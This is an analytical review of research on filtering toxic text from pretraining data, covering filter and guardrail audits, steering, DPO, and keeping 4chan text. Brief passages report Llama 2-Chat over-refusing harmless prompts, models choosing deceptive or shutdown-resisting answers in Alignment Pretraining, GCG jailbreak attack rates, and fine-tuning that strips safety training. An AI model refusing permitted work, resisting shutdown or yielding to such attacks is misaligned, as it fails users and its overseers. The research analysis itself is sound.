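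Targeted training can restore some of a model's missing dialect coverage. *DiaLLM* (2026) adapted models to particular varieties of English, and human raters recognized the resulting text as distinct from standard English, though a model that can imitate a dialect may still misunderstand its speakers. Indian English remained the hardest variety on most measures. Further pretraining and supervised fine-tuning largely determined how well the models did on dialect benchmarks. The preference training that followed made only small and inconsistent differences, so developers who want to repair this coverage should probably add dialect text before that stage.

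## Whether filtering removes harm or moves it

Filtering toxic text from pretraining data might shift harm from some people to others without reducing it much. Chatbot users see fewer insults, but moderators who use the model may miss more hate speech, and speakers of a minority dialect may get worse answers.

### What the claim says

Filtering could move harm in three ways. A model that writes less abuse may also detect less of the abuse written by people. Filtering may help users in general while harming the groups whose text it deletes. And because people will still send toxic text to the finished product, the developer may only have postponed the problem.

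To find out whether a filter removes harm or only moves it, a researcher would have to add up the changes:

net change = extra missed hate speech + extra harm to the deleted groups + extra harm at later stages − toxic output avoided.

Filtering reduces harm if the net change, counting both the harms it prevents and the harms it causes, is negative. If the net change is close to zero, filtering only moves harm. Even strong evidence that filtering causes one particular harm can't show which of these is happening, because it leaves out the rest of the total.

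Most researchers stop short of claiming that filtering leaves the total amount of harm unchanged. Stranisci and Hardmeier call the underrepresentation of vulnerable groups a side effect of a real reduction in harmful content. They distinguish representational harm, which comes from negative portrayals of a group, from allocative harm, which they say includes underrepresentation. A filter that deletes both racist pages and a minority's own writing reduces representational harm but increases allocative harm. Longpre and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a filtered model generates less toxic text but is worse at recognizing it, and neither paper says that the total stays the same.

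### Missed hate speech

In the experiment by Longpre and colleagues, the strictest filter on C4 raised the share of wrongly ranked pairs in the fourth round of DynaHate from 15.8% to 24.4%. The share of hateful posts a moderator would miss also depends on the moderator's threshold, so these figures don't measure it.

If the scores again follow two bell curves of equal width, and the moderator is willing to flag 10 of every 100 harmless texts by mistake, the share of hateful texts caught is

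Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 1.28),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The moderator would miss about 45 of every 100 hateful texts with the unfiltered model, 50 with a filter threshold of 0.5, and 62 with a threshold of 0.3. On these texts, the strictest filter would let through 17 more hateful texts per hundred.

Ordinary posts are very different from these adversarial texts. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) reports that half of the 10,152 texts collected for the fourth round are hateful, but notes that hate speech is rare in real online text. Half of the texts are edited versions of others, changed as little as possible to reverse the correct label. For example, an annotator might replace "black people" with "the local council" in an attack.

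The test also contains only 82 threats among its 5,076 hateful texts. The project's own classifier missed 18% of the threats, compared with 45% of the subtle or implicit abuse. A model that does badly on this test may therefore still catch most of the threats on a real forum.

In a hypothetical forum with 10,000 posts, 100 are hateful, and filtering affects only the detection of those as hard to recognize as the DynaHate texts. If 10 of the hateful posts are that hard, the moderator misses about two more than it would without filtering. If 50 are, it misses about nine more. Neither study measures how common such posts are, but they can't be dismissed because people often try to get hateful posts past a classifier, as Vidgen and colleagues point out.

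### An audit of filters and guardrails

A June 2026 audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, has evidence on the other two ways harm could move. It compares pretraining filters with guardrails, which are separate models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers. Stranisci, Hardmeier and their colleagues argue that filters remove text about marginalized groups from the training data, and guardrails then remove it from the finished product.

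The researchers took 102,727 English documents from the August 2024 Common Crawl release and looked for sentences that mention a person's gender or region of origin. They ran four filters on the text: C4's word list, Hatebase, Dolma's FastText classifier and HateBERT, a language model trained further on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. They also gave the sentences, as if a user had typed them, to three guardrails: Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic model MD-Judge.

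At least one filter flagged 72,659 sentences. For comparison, the auditors took 257,210 sentences from the same documents that no filter had flagged. They measured how far two systems agreed with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. C4's word list had a kappa of about 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, and 0.25 with Llama-Guard. The other filters agreed only weakly with the guardrails. So two modern guardrails make many of the same decisions as an old list of mostly sexual words, and a guardrail can repeat an earlier filter's mistakes. But kappa doesn't distinguish shared mistakes from shared correct decisions, such as flagging actual pornography.

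The guardrails also flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of the sentences that every filter had passed, or about 1.5% to 4.2%. More than two-thirds of Llama-Guard's flags concerned privacy or intellectual property, which none of the filters was designed to detect. But MD-Judge put 2,948 sentences in its representation and toxicity category, which the filters are supposed to cover. If those labels were correct, the later stage had to deal with toxic text that the filters had failed to remove, rather than harm that they had moved.

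The auditors did not train models on filtered and unfiltered data, so they could not test whether models trained on filtered data handle toxic prompts worse or need stricter guardrails. Their audit therefore does not show that filtering shifts harm to a later stage.

### Which groups the systems flagged

The table gives the percentage of sentences flagged, by the group they mention.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women | Central Americans |
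|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

All three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans more often than mentions of the comparison groups. The auditors conclude that all the filters did too, but the pattern is clear only for one filter, C4's word list. Hatebase and Dolma's classifier flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people. The auditors also report that the guardrails flagged mentions of non-binary people more often than mentions of men, but their table shows lower rates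 for non-binary people on two of the three guardrails.

The figures for Central Americans are suspiciously high. A list of mostly sexual words matched 99.3% of the sentences about the region, so many of those sentences may come from pornographic pages. The filter would then be doing what its developers intended, but it would still be a problem that so much of the sampled text about Central Americans was pornographic.

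These percentages are not the share of each group's mentions that a filter would remove from the web. In their earlier experiment on the same Common Crawl release, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that C4's word list removed only 1.6% to 4.2% of mentions of named people. According to the audit's methods section, the newer rates cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. That can't be quite right, because the four filters' rates for cisgender people add up to only 77.3%. If every sentence had at least one flag, they would add up to at least 100%.

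Restricting the comparison to flagged sentences can also create a gap that doesn't exist in the full corpus. Suppose a word list flags 20 sentences about each of two equally common groups, and a second filter flags 20 other sentences about the first group only. The word list then accounts for half of the first group's flagged sentences and all of the second's, even though it flags both groups equally often. The guardrail results may well be right about the direction of the gaps, but the size is uncertain.

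### What two annotators would have kept

Two linguistics undergraduates interning with the team, a man and a woman, read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They could also describe the harm that keeping or removing it might cause. They would have kept 88.5% of the text flagged by filters and 91.3% of that flagged by guardrails.

The auditors deliberately included extra sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so these numbers are not the systems' false-positive rates in normal use. In an invented example, a filter flags 1,000 sentences, and a guardrail agrees on 800 of them. If annotators would keep half of those 800 and 95% of the other 200, they would keep 59% overall. In a sample with one agreed sentence for every four disputed ones, they would keep 86%. Weighting the results could correct for this, as Welbl and colleagues did when they compared human ratings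 with Perspective's scores.

The annotators also kept most of the sample as a whole. They gave the same answer for 85% of the 500 sentences, with a kappa of 0.46, which implies that each kept about 83% if both were equally willing to remove text. They apparently kept flagged sentences at least as often as the rest, so a flag was a poor guide to what they would remove from this sample. That may be because so many disputed sentences were chosen for it.

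The wording of the task matters too. The annotators said whether they would "remove this document" but judged single sentences. The auditors then compared the same answer with both filters and guardrails, although someone might want a model to learn from a racist remark without wanting a chatbot to repeat it.

The auditors accept that two annotators can't represent how people from different cultures judge harm, but argue that two are enough to show that people often disagree with these systems. Their argument is reasonable, but neither percentage should be applied to an entire training corpus.

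### Harm from keeping text and harm from removing it

The written comments may be more useful than the percentages. The auditors grouped the comments by type of harm, and the table shows how many sentences had comments of each type.

| Subject | Reason to remove | Sentences | Reason to keep | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Sexualized commodification | 41 | Visibility of sex workers | 22 |
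| Race | Racialized objectification | 32 | Representation of a group | 37 |
| Politics | Slanted framing | 17 | A political viewpoint | 54 |
| Risk | Encouragement of risky behaviour | 35 | Practical information | 76 |
| Hate | Hate speech and discrimination | 14 | First-person testimony | 16 |

There is an obvious case for keeping some of these sentences. One describes a drag queen in a story as a probable stand-in for the activist Sylvia Rivera. Another, which Dolma's classifier flagged, explains how doctors examine a wart. An annotator pointed out that removing it would take health information away from people with warts.

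The examples about sex work are harder to judge. The auditors list an advertisement for webcam performers as harmful to keep, because an annotator thought it objectified sex workers. They list an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad as harmful to remove, because sex workers might feel unrepresented without it. The two texts are so similar that a filter is unlikely to keep one and delete the other.

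In one political example, either keeping or removing the sentence could cause harm. The sentence accuses the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in large numbers of foreigners as voters, and all three guardrails flagged it. One annotator worried that removing it would lose a political point of view, but immigrants might reasonably see the sentence as an attack on them.

Five of the six examples that the auditors discuss in detail passed every filter, so they illustrate disagreements with guardrails and provide little evidence about what pretraining filters delete. They do show that "harmful" covers several judgments, and that removing a text to prevent one harm may cause another.

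### The case that filtering does reduce harm

The benefits of filtering are large compared with some of the measured losses. In the C4 experiment, the strictest filter cut toxic generation by about half. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 cut it by about a third, with an average recognition loss of under 2%. Toxic output can affect anyone who uses the model, while a recognition loss does harm only if someone relies on the model to recognize abuse.

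Filtering may also reduce the abuse a model produces about the minority groups whose text the filter removes. With prompts that mention gender, race or religion, the share of toxic continuations fell from 3.9% (±0.7 points) to 1.2% (±0.3 points) at the strictest threshold, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

A moderator can also use a separate model. Vidgen and colleagues built their hate speech detector from RoBERTa. Stranisci and Hardmeier place RoBERTa among the early models whose developers did not consider harmful content in the pretraining data. Adding Vidgen and colleagues' first three rounds of examples to the detector's training data raised its F1 on the fourth round from 60.9 to 76.0. Its accuracy on HateCheck, a separate test set for such detectors, rose from 60% to 95%, though some of the added examples targeted the same weaknesses as HateCheck. A company could run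 a detector like this alongside a chatbot trained on heavily filtered data.

This answers much of the concern about missed hate speech, but not all of it. If every available base model were trained on filtered data, developers of moderation tools would have no unfiltered model to start from. A chatbot itself also needs to understand abuse, for example when someone pastes in a threatening message and asks how to respond. Separate detectors can also wrongly silence people. On HateCheck, Perspective correctly classified 90% of the hateful texts but only 48% of the harmless ones.

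A separate model that detects hate speech doesn't improve the chatbot's coverage of dialects. If the chatbot predicts a dialect badly, speakers of that dialect still get worse service, however well the detector works. The second kind of shift, which moves harm from users in general to particular groups, is therefore harder to address than the first.

### What a measure of net harm would need

Filtering causes several kinds of problems, but none of these studies shows that together they do as much harm as filtering prevents. The studies measure different things, such as wrongly ranked pairs, rises in language-model loss and flagged sentences, which have no common unit.

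A study of net harm would have to compare finished products built from models trained on filtered data, unfiltered data and data with random deletions, all with the same post-training and guardrails. It would count toxic replies, missed hate speech, harmless posts removed and misunderstood requests in realistic use. It would need separate counts for each group of people, because harm that is small on average can be large for a minority.

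Deciding whether a filter reduces harm also requires judging how serious each event is. Suppose a filter prevents 500 toxic replies per million conversations but leads to 40 more missed hateful posts and 200 more misunderstood requests from dialect speakers. If a missed post is as bad as five toxic replies and a misunderstood request is as bad as one, the added harm equals 400 toxic replies, so the filter reduces harm overall. If a misunderstood request is as bad as two toxic replies, the added harm equals 600 and the filter increases harm overall.

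More data can't determine how much weight to give each harm. The auditors recommend consulting members of the affected groups about how training data represent them, and the same people could help judge how serious each harm is. They would probably disagree with one another, so researchers should report whether the filter still reduces harm under different weights.

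## Keeping toxic text and correcting the model afterwards

A developer who leaves toxic text in the pretraining data avoids the losses that filtering causes, but gets a base model that writes more abuse. This only makes sense if post-training or steering can correct that model at least as well as it corrects a filtered one. Meta's researchers claimed in 2023 that a less filtered model is easier to correct, but they published no figures. Li and colleagues tested the idea on small models in 2025. Their results mostly support it, although part of the advantage disappears when the two models are compared using corrections that do equal damage to general language ability.

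### Why Meta did not filter Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, both as base models and as chatbots called Llama 2-Chat. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the developers excluded some sites with a lot of personal information from the pretraining data but did no additional filtering. They hoped that limiting the filtering would make the model more useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech, and would avoid the accidental erasure of demographic groups that heavy filtering can cause. They also claimed that Llama 2-Chat needed fewer examples during safety tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to avoid harmful answers.

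*Dolma* (2024), which describes the corpus of the same name, reviews how other developers prepared their data and concludes that Meta apparently skipped toxicity filtering and left toxic output to be dealt with at a later stage of training. Meta's own wording varies, and in one place its researchers say only that they "refrained from aggressively filtering" the data. Others may have already filtered some of the datasets before Meta used them.

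The audits of C4 and the experiment by Longpre and colleagues support Meta's concerns about demographic groups and hate speech. The evidence that keeping toxic text makes safety tuning easier is much weaker. Meta's researchers say they observed this, but they don't report how many examples any model needed. Two of the three papers they cite, the 2021 studies by Welbl and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, measured how detoxification affects minority groups but didn't compare how many examples filtered and unfiltered models need.

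Meta measured how toxic its data were by running a classifier on every line in a 10% sample of the corpus and averaging the scores within each document. About 0.2% of the English documents had an average of 0.5 or more. Averaging keeps this figure low because one toxic line hardly changes the score of a long document.

Given prompts from ToxiGen, the dataset of statements about minority groups, the Llama 2 base models produced toxic continuations 21% to 26% of the time, depending on model size. The figure was 22% to 23% for Llama 1 and 14.5% for the smaller of two Falcon models, from a rival developer. Meta's researchers speculated that Llama 2 did no better than its competitors because they had filtered so lightly. According to *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), Meta reported 0% toxic output on ToxiGen prompts from Llama 2-Chat, the post-trained version.

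Safety tuning therefore removed everything that this test could detect. But Meta had no filtered version of Llama 2 to tune in the same way, so nobody can tell whether the unfiltered data helped. The tuning also made the chatbot refuse more harmless requests as the researchers added safety examples. It wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but did so much more often on a set of 210 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

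### Superposition and entanglement

Li and colleagues at Harvard proposed a reason why a model might be easier to correct if it has seen more toxic text. Their argument starts from the common finding that a concept, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. A model has to represent far more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. Researchers call this superposition.

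Superposition makes steering less precise. If developers shift the activations by an amount α along the toxicity direction, they also shift them along the direction of any other feature j by

α × (v(toxicity) · v(j)),

where each v is a direction of length 1 and the dot product is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Suppose that the toxicity direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction for informal language. Moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity then also moves them 8 units away from informality, and the model starts to sound stiff. With a cosine of 0.2, the side effect is only 2 units.

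Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

entanglement of i = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|.

A value of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another feature. The measure uses the absolute value because opposite directions interfere just as much as identical ones.

If a model has N features in M dimensions, and N is greater than M, at least one feature must have an entanglement of

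√[(N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)]

or more. For three features in a flat plane, the minimum is 0.5, which the model reaches by spacing the three lines evenly, 60 degrees apart. A single feature can do better at the expense of the others. If two of the lines are 20 degrees apart and the third is 80 degrees from both, the third has an entanglement of only 0.17, while the other two have 0.94. The question is then whether the training data affect which features get the uncrowded positions.

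### A toy experiment

The researchers trained tiny transformers with four dimensions for passing information between layers. The training text came from three simple generators, each of which cycled through the same four symbols in its own fixed order. Each generator could start at any symbol, giving 12 distinct sequences, and the researchers treated each sequence as a feature. For 12 features in four dimensions, the formula gives a minimum of 0.43.

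The researchers made one generator rarer than the other two and varied how much text it contributed. They trained ten models on each mixture, with different random starting values. When the generator was rare, its features were more entangled than those of the other two. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement fell sharply toward the average for the other features, about 0.8. That is well above 0.43, so the models were far from spacing the directions evenly.

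By analogy, a model trained on filtered text may store toxicity in a direction that it shares with more common concepts, and steering will then damage those concepts too. The analogy is loose because toxicity depends on context, while a sequence of symbols is either present or absent. The experiment also shows only that a rare feature catches up with the others as it becomes more common, so it doesn't support making toxic text unusually frequent.

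### Adding 4chan to C4

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They used the same amount of C4 for every version and added posts from the forum 4chan until these made up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. This increased the total from 20.1 billion tokens to as many as 25.7 billion. They trained each version twice, with different random seeds.

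The posts came from /pol/, 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racist, sexist and obscene remarks, according to *Generative Data Refinement* (2025). Li and colleagues chose it as an extreme contrast to C4, which they treat as almost entirely clean. They included 25%, which they describe as deliberately excessive, to make sure the best proportion fell within the range.

The base models got steadily better at recognizing toxic text as the proportion of 4chan text in their pretraining data rose. The researchers tested this by showing each model four examples and then asking it whether a statement from ToxiGen was toxic. Longpre and colleagues had found the same pattern in models they fine-tuned for the task, and had predicted that it would also hold for prompted models. This result is some evidence for their prediction.

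The added text did little harm to general ability. The average score on eight common benchmarks stayed at 51% or 52%. The researchers also used MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, to compare models trained on the same number of tokens. Accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. Guessing would score 25%, so none of these models knew much about the subjects, and the small gain may not carry over to a more capable model.

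### What the probes found

The researchers then looked for representations of toxicity inside the models. Olmo-1B has 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. For each of the 384 heads, the researchers trained a linear probe to tell toxic ToxiGen statements from harmless ones using only that head's activations. They held back a fifth of the 8,960 statements for testing.

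On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The 4chan model also had more attention heads with very accurate probes. This matters more for inference-time intervention than the average does, because the method steers only the heads with the most accurate probes.

This confidence interval was calculated using the heads as the sample, so it shows that these models differ but is weaker evidence that another pair of training runs would differ in the same way. The researchers also did not measure entanglement in Olmo-1B. A probe can become more accurate without the toxicity direction moving away from other directions, so the claim that toxicity became less entangled in Olmo-1B is an inference from the toy experiment.

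To get a rough idea of what the toxicity direction contains, the researchers also listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to it in each model. About 6 were toxic in the clean model and 11 in the 4chan model. The clean model's list includes "Gay", and the 4chan model's list includes "Jew" and "Jews". Steering away from the toxicity direction might therefore make a model avoid both insulting gay or Jewish people and mentioning them. Xu and colleagues found that kind of damage in detoxified versions of GPT-2, but Li and colleagues did not test for it.

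### How well correction worked

For steering, the researchers shifted the activations of the 30 best heads away from toxicity at three strengths. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and a prompt that asked for respectful and unbiased output. They had each model continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the continuations from 0 to 100 with Perspective. They measured how much general language ability suffered by calculating the loss on ordinary web pages.

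The table compares the clean model with the one that had 10% 4chan text. Lower is better throughout.

| Correction | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
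| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model before correction, but less toxic on both tests after any of the corrections. Weak steering cut its ToxiGen score by two-thirds and barely affected its loss, but it cut the clean model's score by only an eighth.

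The steered models' toxicity fell as the proportion of 4chan text rose to 10%, then increased again, though it stayed below that of the clean model. Recognition kept improving over the whole range. Better recognition therefore can't fully explain why correction became easier, because the models with the most 4chan text were the best at recognition but not the easiest to steer.

### Comparing corrections at equal cost

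The same steering strength raised the 4chan model's loss more than the clean model's. Medium steering raised it by 0.23, compared with 0.12 for the clean model, and strong steering raised it by 0.61, compared with 0.28. An increase of 0.61 multiplies perplexity by about 1.8, so some of the drop in toxicity under strong steering may occur because the model no longer writes coherent text. These figures are also hard to reconcile with the theory's prediction that steering a less entangled feature should have fewer side effects. However, the same setting may simply move the activations further in one model than in the other.

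Comparing the models at similar loss is fairer than comparing them at the same steering strength. The clean model with strong steering has a loss of 2.88, close to the 2.85 of the 4chan model with medium steering. The 4chan model still does much better on ToxiGen, scoring 8.2 compared with 19.8 (lower is better), but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts, scoring 14.3 compared with 13.3.

Drawing straight lines between the published results gives estimates at other levels of loss, marked here with an asterisk.

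| Loss | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5* | 16.3 | 23.8* | 20.1 |
| 2.72 | 28.3 | 13.4* | 20.4 | 18.1* |
| 2.85 | 21.4* | 8.2 | 14.7* | 14.3 |

On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model's advantage shrinks from nearly 4 points to almost nothing as the steering gets stronger. If the scores are percentages of the 3,000 prompts, the choice of prompts alone could produce a one-point difference. Adding 4chan text would therefore help on both tests when the steering is light, but mainly on ToxiGen when it is strong.

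Li and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they claim that the 4chan model with weak steering removes more toxicity than all their baselines and has the lowest loss. Strong steering of the clean model gave a lower score on RealToxicityPrompts (13.3 compared with 20.1), though at a higher loss, and the clean model with weak steering or a prompt had a slightly lower loss. The claim does hold on both tests against two baselines that added toxicity labels to the pretraining text.

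The ToxiGen result deserves less trust for several reasons. The steering directions apparently come from probes trained on ToxiGen statements, so this test is close to what the researchers optimised. The statements concern minority groups, who are also the main targets of abuse on /pol/. Perspective tends to give higher toxicity scores to text that mentions such groups, so a steered model could lower its toxicity score by not mentioning them. The study had no human raters, who could have checked for this.

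### Fine-tuning and preference training

Most developers correct their models with fine-tuning and preference training, so the results for those methods matter more in practice than the steering results. Supervised fine-tuning did little for either model, reducing the ToxiGen score to 39.3 for the clean model and 37.6 for the 4chan model. It still removed the 4chan model's initial disadvantage, even though the fine-tuning data consisted of general instructions, mathematics and code.

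DPO produced a much larger difference, as the results for all the mixtures show.

| 4chan text | ToxiGen after fine-tuning | ToxiGen after DPO | RealToxicityPrompts after fine-tuning | RealToxicityPrompts after DPO | Loss after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 | 28.0 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 | 25.8 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 | 25.8 | 13.2 | 2.74 |
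| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 26.4 | 16.0 | 2.75 |

The clean model was about as toxic after DPO as after fine-tuning. The model trained with 10% 4chan text scored half as high on RealToxicityPrompts after DPO as after fine-tuning. The extra loss was tiny, so the objection to strong steering, that models should be compared at equal loss, doesn't apply here. This is the study's best evidence that keeping toxic text could help an ordinary chatbot.

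It is also a little puzzling, because the preference data, UltraFeedback, rewards generally good answers and does not focus on toxicity. Perhaps a model that recognizes toxic language well can more easily learn that the preferred answers avoid it. Li and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they report no margins of error for the fine-tuned models. They also don't settle Meta's original claim, because they gave every model the same correction and did not measure how many examples each one needed.

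### Resistance to attacks

The researchers also attacked four models with GCG, a method that uses a model's internals to search for a string of text that makes it comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attacks succeeded on 80% of requests to the clean model and 82% of requests to the 4chan model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model.

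The final gap is only 15 out of 200 requests, which chance could easily explain. The strongly steered 4chan model also had a much higher loss than the clean one (3.23 compared with 2.88), and a model that writes worse may also be worse at carrying out harmful requests. The experiment gives little reason to think that toxic pretraining data protects against attacks.

### Adding 4chan is different from not filtering

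Li and colleagues published the study at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and call it a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data. That claim is too strong for a study that used one small model, two runs per mixture and about 20 to 26 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models on 550 billion tokens. The best proportion of toxic text could easily change with scale, and Li and colleagues advise developers to determine it by experiment.

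The toxic mixtures also contained more text, about 2 billion extra tokens at 10% toxic data, and the only comparison with equal numbers of tokens is on MMLU. It seems unlikely that a tenth more data alone would halve a steered model's toxicity score. The kind of text is a bigger concern, because forum posts are short, informal and argumentative, and C4 may contain too little of such language. Adding the same amount of harmless forum discussion would show whether the improvement came from the abuse or just from more everyday conversation.

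*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested deletion with a control of this sort, using a very small corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences significantly reduced the model's bias and slightly harmed its performance. Deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance just as much but reduced bias less. In that experiment, the loss in performance came from having less text, and the toxic sentences themselves made the model more biased. This result is about bias during pretraining, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that later correction works better on a model that has seen toxic text.

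The experiment differs most from a developer's real choice in the kind of toxic text involved. The experiment added 4chan, while a developer who turns off a toxicity filter gets back violent novels, court reports, rap lyrics and heated comment threads, along with some hate speech. The classifier Meta used labeled only 0.2% of the documents in Llama 2's data as toxic, while the best mixture in the experiment was 10% 4chan. The two figures measure different things, but hatred is probably far less concentrated in an unfiltered crawl than in that mixture.

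The baseline was C4, which had already been filtered with a word list that removed much of the text in African American English and many pages about gay and lesbian people. Adding posts from /pol/ does not restore that text, so the experiment can't show whether keeping toxic text prevents the demographic erasure that worried Meta. Mohri and colleagues come closer to testing the actual choice of whether to filter, because they compared raw Common Crawl with filtered versions, but they did not measure toxic output or try to correct it.

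### Evidence from related experiments

No independent team appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment as of October 2026. The nearest parallel concerns misalignment rather than toxicity. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether training a model on text about misaligned AI systems, such as ones that deceive people or resist being shut down, makes it choose such actions itself. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data that included about 1% synthetic documents, then tested them on questions with one aligned and one misaligned answer.

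All the models received the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned answer before and after.

| Pretraining data | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Misaligned examples added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misaligned examples added only in the last 9% of training | 67% | 45% |
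| Misaligned examples added only in the final 1% | 74% | 46% |
| Aligned examples added throughout | 9% | 13% |

The model that saw bad examples throughout pretraining was worse than both the unfiltered and the filtered model before post-training, but better than both afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest it may have been easier to correct, for the reason Li and colleagues give. But when the same kind of text appeared only late in training, it made the finished model worse. If toxic language works the same way, a developer who leaves it spread through the corpus should get a better result than one who adds a batch at the end.

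However, the model trained on aligned examples chose the misaligned answer about half as often after post-training as the one trained on misaligned examples. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the runs with different seeds. The result also may not apply to toxicity, because a multiple-choice question about shutdown is very different from a prompt that invites an insult.

Rathi and Radford tested how well developers can control a model on a subject they have filtered from its training data. They taught models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. When they had filtered out whole medical documents, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. This fits the idea that a model needs some exposure to a subject before it can learn a rule about it. But when they had removed only the medical tokens and kept the rest of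 each document, the model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions.

How the filter works may therefore matter as much as whether the developer filters. But this, like Rathi and Radford's probe results, may not apply to toxic text, because most of the words in toxic text are familiar to the model.

O'Brien and colleagues propose a limit to the argument for keeping bad data. They suspect the argument applies to propensities, such as writing insults or going along with harmful requests, which a model can show without precise knowledge. It should not apply to technical facts about biological weapons, because these come from few documents and a model can't use them if it never learned them. This distinction would explain why their own filter worked well against dangerous knowledge, but it is a hypothesis that they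 did not test on toxic text.

### When someone removes the correction

Li and colleagues were partly inspired by earlier research which found that preference training bypasses the mechanisms that produce toxic output but leaves them in place. Further fine-tuning can bring the toxic behaviour back, even unintentionally. Li's team reasoned that if post-training can't erase a model's knowledge of toxicity, developers might as well strengthen that knowledge and use it to control the model.

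The same finding also counts against the strategy, because if the correction fails or someone removes it, the user is left with a base model that scores 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts instead of 31.2. Steering is especially easy to remove because the developer applies it each time the model runs rather than building it into the parameters. Li and colleagues did not test how quickly further fine-tuning would undo the correction in either model.

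This risk depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs its chatbot on its own servers can apply the correction to every conversation, but it loses that control if it publishes the parameters. Meta published the base versions of Llama 2 as well as the chatbots, and its researchers warned that developers should deploy the models only after significant safety tuning.

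## Filtering first and post-training afterwards

The main argument for filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data as well as post-training the model is that filtering still helps if the post-training is undone. Post-training may suppress a behaviour without removing it, and a company that publishes a model's parameters cannot stop people from fine-tuning away its safety training. If the company had also filtered the pretraining data, the remaining base model would write less abuse because it had learned less of it.

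Recent experiments support the argument fairly well for technical knowledge. The argument is weaker for toxic language, because a model trained on filtered data still learns a good deal of it. Even with the strictest filter that Longpre and colleagues applied to C4, the model wrote something toxic in response to 55% of toxic prompts.

### What preference training leaves in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced how DPO makes a model less toxic. They used GPT-2 medium, the model that Xu and colleagues had detoxified three years earlier. Parts of such a model compute, roughly,

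output = Σ f(kᵢ · x) × vᵢ,

where x is the list of activations coming in, kᵢ is the pattern that unit i responds to, and vᵢ is what the unit adds when it responds. The function f is close to zero when its input is negative, so a unit that does not match the pattern adds almost nothing.

Lee and colleagues found units whose vᵢ pushed the model towards insults and obscenities. DPO barely changed these units, but it made many small changes elsewhere that together shifted the activations so that the units switched on less often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that kᵢ · x was 2 for some sentence before DPO and −3 afterwards. The unit would no longer switch on for that sentence, although its vᵢ would still be there. The researchers then brought the toxic output back by making the units easier to switch on.

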